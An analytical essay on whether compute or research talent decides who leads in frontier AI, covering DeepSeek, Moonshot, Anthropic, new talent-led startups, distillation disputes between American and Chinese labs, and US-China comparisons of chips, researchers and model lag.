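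Money mattered more to DeepSeek by 2026. In May it raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first funding round with outside investors, with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, putting in 40 per cent. It was soon looking for more, partly to add computing capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

A transcript of Liang's meeting with investors leaked that summer, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated part of it. Liang has not confirmed that it is genuine. In it, he names another constraint, expertly labelled training data, and says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. He says more money or chips would not speed this up much, because the work takes time and American labs had started earlier. He also says that research into new ways of learning needs ideas and very few chips. Both remarks would help persuade investors that a lab with few chips can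 catch up. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that researchers could pursue their own projects as long as compute was available, which fits these remarks less well.

### Moonshot and Meituan

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, made its best-known compute saving by replacing the usual optimiser, AdamW, with Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any proposed change to a matrix can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon leaves out S so that a few strong directions can't dominate the change.

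Moonshot adapted Muon to larger models and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. That July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's. At this scale Muon made some of the model's attention scores grow out of control, so Moonshot had to add a correction that shrinks the parameters responsible.

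The Muon optimizer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 did not overtake the best closed models. A lab with ten times Moonshot's compute can also use Muon, and if both labs halve the compute they need, the gap between them is still tenfold. A published efficiency gain therefore helps a small lab catch up only until its rivals adopt it.

The food delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's achievement was training the model without Nvidia chips. Popularity on OpenRouter depends heavily on price, so it is weak evidence of how close LongCat was to the frontier. GLM-5.3 from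 Z.ai, the strongest model with downloadable weights on an index of cybersecurity skill, is a better guide to the gap. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Did talent come first at Anthropic?

Anthropic is the only developer to reach the front with clearly less compute than its main rivals. But it was never short of compute the way DeepSeek was. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic's compute at about half of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's at the end of 2024, and at two-thirds of OpenAI's and three-quarters of DeepMind's a year later.

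Anthropic did have talent before it had much compute. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021. They included Amodei, Tom Brown, who was lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and McCandlish, who were two of the main authors on the 2020 scaling laws paper. Few others knew as much about training large language models, and investors backed that knowledge before the company had a product.

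Teams with less compute also achieved good results before the largest growth in compute. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with 38.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 48.9 per cent for o1. Anthropic had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the time. On AIME, however, Claude scored 16 per cent and o1 scored 79.2 per cent. Part of Anthropic's success may therefore lie in choosing to focus on software engineering, a commercially valuable skill.

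Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold during 2025, faster than any other leading lab's. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites the company in arguing that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier labs' expansion. Axios reported that investors liked Anthropic's relative caution and by April 2026 were less keen on shares in OpenAI, which had spent "ferociously on compute."

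OpenAI spent more than twice as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about four-fifths of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend that year. OpenAI's rate was probably above its average for the year by then, though, and Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity. Still, when Anthropic's models led the general rankings in the autumn of 2026, the company no longer had much less compute than OpenAI.

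The order of events therefore supports the talent view up to about the end of 2024. After that, good models brought in customers and money, which paid for chips that made better models possible. Anthropic's record suggests that a very skilled team can overcome a twofold compute disadvantage, but it can't show that the team would have stayed ahead if the disadvantage had lasted or grown.

### Companies founded on famous researchers

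In 2025, Sequoia Capital named Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek as new labs that claimed talent as their main advantage. If a few exceptional people were enough, SSI and Thinking Machines should have done very well.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Within a year, SSI raised about $3 billion with roughly 20 employees and no product, and arranged to use Google's chips. Daniel Gross, another co-founder and its chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025. SSI had released no model by the end of 2025, though it had never planned to sell anything before it built a safe superintelligence.

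Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with other researchers from OpenAI. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia. That October it released its first product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt open models trained by other companies. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta the same month, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

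Gul's November 2026 list of seven American model makers includes neither company. The list isn't meant to be complete, but a model that rivalled Claude or GPT-6 would have been hard to overlook.

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI trails its rivals by less in research compute than in money raised, because they use much of their compute to serve customers and develop products. The gap in research compute is still large. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 alone, more than SSI had raised in total.

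Famous researchers with $2 billion or $3 billion did not quickly produce a leading model at either company, whereas xAI, with far more chips, led some rankings within two years. The departures also show that an advantage in people can be fragile, since rivals with more compute can hire them away. These results don't refute the talent view, because both companies are young and SSI is looking for a new method, which might take years to find and then matter a great deal.

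### The small teams that nobody counts

DeepSeek attracts attention because it succeeded. Suppose 50 small labs each have a 3 per cent chance of producing a model that surprises the leaders. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78 per cent

At least one small lab is then likely to have a famous success, even though almost all of them fail. To judge whether talent can make up for compute, we would need to count every able team with few chips, including those that closed, sold themselves or gave up training their own models, and nobody has a full list. According to Sequoia Capital, several American labs folded around 2024 because they could not pay for larger models, leaving five "finalists", each backed by a rich company or a great deal of capital. Liang expected only two or three of DeepSeek's six main Chinese startup rivals to survive.

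DeepSeek produced latent attention, GRPO, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 within about a year, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole record. One success is enough to prove that a lab can match a model like Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the compute, but an investor or a government can't infer from it how often that will happen.

DeepSeek also had an unusual amount of compute for a small lab. Thanks to High-Flyer, it was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the introduction to Liang's 2024 interview. Of China's seven best-known AI startups, DeepSeek most surprised the American leaders, and it had started with exceptional access to chips as well as good researchers.

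## How quickly does know-how spread between labs?

DeepSeek published its inventions, so rivals could start using them at once. The leading American labs publish much less, so their methods spread more slowly. Researchers who know a lab's methods are far more valuable if those methods stay secret for years than if they reach rivals within months. When methods spread that quickly, a lead based on talent is short and compute does more to separate the firms.

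A rough calculation shows what a delay costs. Suppose the best methods become g times as efficient each year. To match the leader's results, a lab whose methods are m months out of date needs more compute by a factor of

g^(m/12)

Most estimates put g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, between three and six. A lab that gets new methods three months late therefore needs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute to match the leader, a gap about the size of OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025. A lab that gets them a year late needs three to six times as much. Even short delays therefore matter among the leading labs, and a lab that keeps finding new methods can stay ahead even if rivals copy each one quickly.

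### Publication and open weights

A lab can learn almost all of a design from a paper. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from other companies' models, but it borrowed heavily from their publications. The model's mix of short-range and full attention follows Google's Gemma 3, and its compressed mixture-of-experts layers follow a design from Nvidia.

Papers are a less reliable guide to whether a design will help in a different system. Microsoft AI warns that the benefit of a new method often shrinks as compute grows, so it ran its own tests at several sizes. For example, DeepSeek had replaced the usual penalty for using experts unevenly. Microsoft AI found that the older kind of penalty worked about as well, provided the software measured usage across the whole batch of training data. A lab that reads about a method still has to pay for such tests.

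Open weights let anyone run a model, adapt it and train another model on its answers, but they do not include the training data or the experiments that failed. American labs learn from Chinese labs' open models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines did its own pretraining for its Inkling model but started the fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

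### Staff who change jobs

A researcher who changes jobs knows which ideas worked at the old lab and which failed. The code and training data should stay behind, and the new employer may lack the chips or software that the old methods relied on. Meta's recovery after it hired from its rivals suggests that this knowledge is valuable, although its extra chips may have helped too.

Researchers' job moves do not clearly favour labs with little compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with far fewer chips, but that others leave universities for the richest companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which probably limits how much know-how reaches Chinese labs by this route.

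### What a rival's product gives away

A new product shows rivals that something is possible, so they know where to put their effort. An older example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but only outlined its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

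The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted structure directly from sets of related protein sequences, but they did not know its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2. With only an outline of the method, the academics had reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but had not matched it, by the time DeepMind published the details.

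Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The estimate appears to assume the ordinary 16-bit speed of the V100 chips that RoseTTAFold's academic developers used. If they ran the chips' faster matrix units at the same share of peak speed, the total would be about four times higher.

Reasoning models spread even faster. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning as well as the training method. Other labs still followed within months:

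| Developer | Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | 4 × 10^25 (for o1) |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | – |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – |

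The figures for o1 and R1 come from Epoch AI, which calls its o1 figure speculative. The figure for Alibaba's model comes from applying the usual rule to the pretraining of its base model, which has 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of how fast the method spread. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the table suggests. But Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement, five months before releasing a reasoning model.

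The method was also cheap for a lab that already had a strong pretrained model, as R1's small training cost showed. A lab without one could have learned the same method but gained much less from it.

### Can a lab copy its way to the front?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. These labs can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. A gain that rivals share, such as the one from the Muon optimiser, leaves the gap as wide as before, so a method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

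Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute invent faster. These labs can take more risks, but richer labs can run more experiments, pay researchers more and gain more from methods that depend on scale. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. But the transformer needed only a small training run, so those companies' advantage may have been mainly in their people.

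Rich labs also copy from others, by reading papers and studying open models. Copying takes time, and a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. An effect of that size gives little reason to think that copying could offset a tenfold gap in compute, although the study measured market value rather than compute.

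Distillation looks more promising for the follower than for the leader because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. The leader can still distil from its own unreleased models.

### How much compute does distillation save?

In the original, technical sense of distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders train on its written answers instead. They can start very soon after a release. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

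DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller Qwen models. The table gives their scores in per cent:

| Model | AIME (mathematics contest) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

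Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. Because the reduction varies so much between tests, any one test is a poor guide to how much less compute a given level of general ability requires. The smallest model distilled from R1 achieves 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME.

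There is little evidence from wider sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

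Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If the saving were fourfold, a 2.5-fold gap would remain. That is not much larger than the twofold disadvantage Anthropic overcame, so a distilling lab with exceptional researchers might get close to the front.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on reasoning taken from its models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader accusation in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, mainly on coding, reasoning and the use of tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September, with accusations against seven labs. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges with Claude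 that the company attributes to each lab:

| Lab | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

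Anthropic gave no count for the seventh lab, SenseTime. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Rivals can evidently start distilling a new model long before they understand how it works.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including those three, of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run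 Global Times.

The evidence looks weaker for a narrower accusation, made in July by the White House official Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that nobody had shown evidence that this had produced Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's own September report says that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to the older Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up.

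### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, responded to the February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have mattered. MiniMax and Moonshot together may have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve their later training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples.

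But Lambert thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese labs' progress. In RL a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute, so a lab cannot borrow this stage from a rival. A stronger model's answers are also hard to use well, and training on them sometimes makes the student worse. Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes distillation as most useful for getting started in a new field, such as difficult physics problems, after which a lab still has a great deal of filtering and RL to do. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as RL's share of the work grows, and thinks Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have helped train Kimi K3.

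The September figures weaken Lambert's point about DeepSeek, since 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is about 80 times the earlier count. Some of those exchanges were requests from DeepSeek's own customers that it passed on to Claude, and the number that became training data is unknown. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, while Lambert builds open models and benefits from loose rules.

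AsiaOne quotes an American official who considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the same reporters that distillation was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren (2026) also argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models would not slow the Chinese labs much.

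A test of these views may be under way. In October Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Yet Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind American ones during 2027, though tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

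### Does know-how now stay inside longer?

Leading labs have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020 but did not do the same for o1. Google briefly showed users the full reasoning of its Gemini models and then hid it, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning reduces what others can learn. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许超, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic test in which a model distilled from Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 71.8 per cent for one distilled from summaries.

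Labs also restrict some of their strongest models to internal use or chosen customers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored about seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own capability index. Anthropic can use such a model to produce training data months before any rival can query it.

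Rivals can also use a released model for engineering work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments and the software for training its own models. Fable 5 came with limits on how far it would help others develop frontier language models. Anthropic at first hid these limits from users, then apologised in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Practical engineering skill probably spreads more slowly than ideas do. xAI could buy the same chips as its rivals but apparently got far less work out of them. gw suspects that OpenAI needed about two years to fix its pretraining. If so, even though researchers move between the leading labs, OpenAI did not quickly learn the solution from Anthropic, whose loss kept falling in the meantime.

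Know-how may spread faster when rivals can see it in the product. Anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering, and several labs knew enough to try the same thing. A better filter for training text or a faster way to move data between chips leaves no obvious trace in the product, so rivals may not know it exists. A lab with many such small improvements could keep its advantage much longer than OpenAI kept its lead in reasoning, and would have good reason to pay the people who understand them to stay.

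## What does the comparison between the United States and China show?

Comparing China and the United States is a rough test of whether compute or talent decides who leads, because each country is ahead in one of them. By a widely used count, more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, but American companies have far more compute. China should be ahead or very close if the number of good researchers decides who leads, and the United States should have a clear lead if compute does.

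### Counting researchers

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang made the count for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting, and their sample covers more than 10,000 of those authors.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
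| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Top institution | Google | Peking University |

The 2022 sample was much smaller, so some of the change may be chance. The United States still gains from migration. Only 13 per cent of the 2025 authors took their first degree there, and 89 per cent of those stayed, so they make up about 12 per cent of the sample. About two-thirds of the authors working in the United States must therefore have taken their first degree elsewhere. For every American graduate in the sample working in China, 30 Chinese graduates work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment thinks more Chinese researchers stay at home because jobs there are easier to find and American visas are harder to get.

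Counting conference authors is a weak way to measure who builds frontier models. A student who ran one experiment counts as much as the person who had the idea. Much of the work a lab needs, such as keeping a large cluster running or filtering training text, rarely leads to a conference paper. The leading American labs also keep their best methods secret. Google may have lost first place because it publishes less, and if American labs stop publishing, the American share will fall even if no researchers leave the country.

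The talent view is mostly about a few hundred people at a handful of labs, and a sample of 10,000 authors can't show where the best of them work. The sample is a better guide to how many able graduates a lab can recruit locally, as DeepSeek did.

### Counting chips

Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American compute is seven times China's and says the gap is still widening. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research.

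Some of the best evidence comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted the cooling units outside each building, because a building's cooling capacity limits how much power its chips can use. From these counts and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

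China does not seem to have closed the gap by spreading its chips over more sites. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. The 907,000 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or two-fifths of what OpenAI alone was using three months earlier.

The gap in new production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

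Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests because they also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates their legal purchases at more than 460,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of that is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. It does arithmetic slowly but moves data in and out of memory very fast, so it may be better than an H100 at serving users. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates what China can do with these chips once a model is trained.

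Electricity is a much smaller problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, so the United States has little more than twice as much.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. A 7-month gap usually means that an American model reached the same level 7 months earlier.

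The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, finding it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) estimated models' capabilities much as Epoch AI's index does, from tests of cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

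On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. The difference came mostly from less familiar tasks. In one mathematics competition, the model scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its figure more convincing than DeepSeek's.

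Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised the same problem in July. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or work as an agent, and that none covered long texts or cybersecurity. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a joint American and British test of cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

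| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models, on Epoch AI's index | 7 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Leading labs, by Wang's judgement | 6–9 |

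These figures do not show the lag clearly widening. The lag in late 2026 was probably within the range of the previous three years, and K3 may have shortened it for a while. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slight increase from the three months estimated in an October 2025 analysis, but they compared open models with closed ones, and not all open models are Chinese. Some people in the industry expect the lag to grow. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as suspecting that it already has, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months.

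News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score, and those figures have fallen sharply. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Yet Caixin Global (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7 per cent in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. In October, the state-owned China Daily gave about 3 per cent as the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

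The gap between two countries' test scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 every six months in both countries, and China is six months behind. When the American model scores 50 per cent, the Chinese one scores 27. Two years later they score 98 and 95. The gap has fallen from 23 points to 3 because the test has become too easy.

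A lag measured in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so a seven-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2023. All these measures also leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement in April 2026, according to scaling01.

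### Is the lag shorter than the compute gap suggests?

The United States leads, as the compute view predicts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China's large population will not make up for its lack of chips. Algorithmic secrets leak too quickly for either country to keep a big advantage in methods, the United States probably has better methods already, and researchers need compute to find new ones. Feith reports that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent, like those at DeepSeek, have named access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

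Supporters of the talent view reply that a country with a seventh or a ninth of the compute should be much further behind than seven months. A rough calculation shows how far behind. If two countries use the same methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the follower's lag in years is

lag = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The industry's compute grows about 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold, so effective compute grows about 10- to 20-fold. At that rate, a ninefold gap in compute predicts a lag of 9 to 12 months, and a sevenfold gap predicts 8 to 10. The measured average is slightly shorter, at seven months. If distillation had the same effect as quadrupling the lagging country's compute, the ninefold gap would shrink to 2.25-fold and the predicted lag to 3 or 4 months.

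The lag therefore doesn't imply that Chinese researchers are better than American ones. They could still be very good, since nobody knows how much compute distillation saves or how long new methods take to reach China. The calculation assumes that labs' training runs grow in step with their total compute, which has not been true of most recent Claude models.

The lag is also short because a small number of chips is enough for one good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly concludes that China has enough chips to match the largest American runs despite a big overall deficit. At 40 per cent of their top speed, Horinger's chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Most of the Claude models of 2026 needed less compute than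 that. But Chinese labs lack the compute to run many experiments and serve many users at the same time.

For every 100 NeurIPS authors working in the United States, 59 worked in China in 2022 and 121 in 2025, yet China's lag did not clearly shrink. This is some evidence against the view that the number of researchers decides who leads. However, new researchers may need several years to make a difference, and a growing compute gap could have offset their contribution.

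The two counts also make this test look more decisive than it is. Wang notes that American labs attract many of the best Chinese researchers with higher pay, more compute and strong colleagues. If we could count only the people capable of leading frontier research, the United States might be ahead in talent as well as compute, and its lead in frontier AI would then support either view.

### Rented chips, customers and copying

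Chinese developers can train on chips they do not own. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips give Tencent nearly half as much compute as the Horinger site. Such deals were legal in May 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment described them, but American rules have since become stricter.

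If cloud providers track how much US compute China rents, they do not share the figure publicly, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is nearly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

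Renting changes both sides of the ratio because it takes compute from one and adds it to the other. Suppose American companies own nine units of compute and Chinese companies own one. If the Chinese companies rent half a unit from the Americans, the ratio of compute in use falls from 9:1 to less than 6:1.

American labs also use a lot of compute to serve customers. This took about 40 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with 21 per cent at MiniMax and 5 per cent at Z.ai. If those shares were typical of each country, a ninefold gap in total compute would mean only about a sixfold gap in research compute. The Chinese shares are probably not typical, since ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But anyone can run an open model, so other companies supply part of the compute needed to serve it. Bresnick (2026) points out in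 *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread this way.

Copying from the leaders makes Chinese labs look more efficient than they would be if they had to discover everything themselves. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that their researchers could take the lead with the compute they have.

The United States and China also differ in spending and aims. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings. Per company, the American figure is about nine times as much a year. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, blames Chinese startups' shortage of compute on limited capital as well as export controls. Beijing adds to the shortage by restricting purchases of Nvidia chips to support domestic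 ones. Brookings also describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in racing to build the most capable system. Gul adds that China spreads its effort over dozens of developers, while the American frontier consists largely of three, so the best Chinese lab may have a smaller share of its country's chips than OpenAI or Anthropic has.

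## How much depends on how a lab is run?

A lab's progress depends on execution as well as on chips and researchers. Execution means how well the lab chooses which models to train, divides compute among teams, decides when to drop an idea and keeps large training runs going. If the same people with the same chips would progress faster under another organisation, the difference is due to execution, not talent.

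Execution can be added to the formula that Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt:

rate of progress ∝ E × (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

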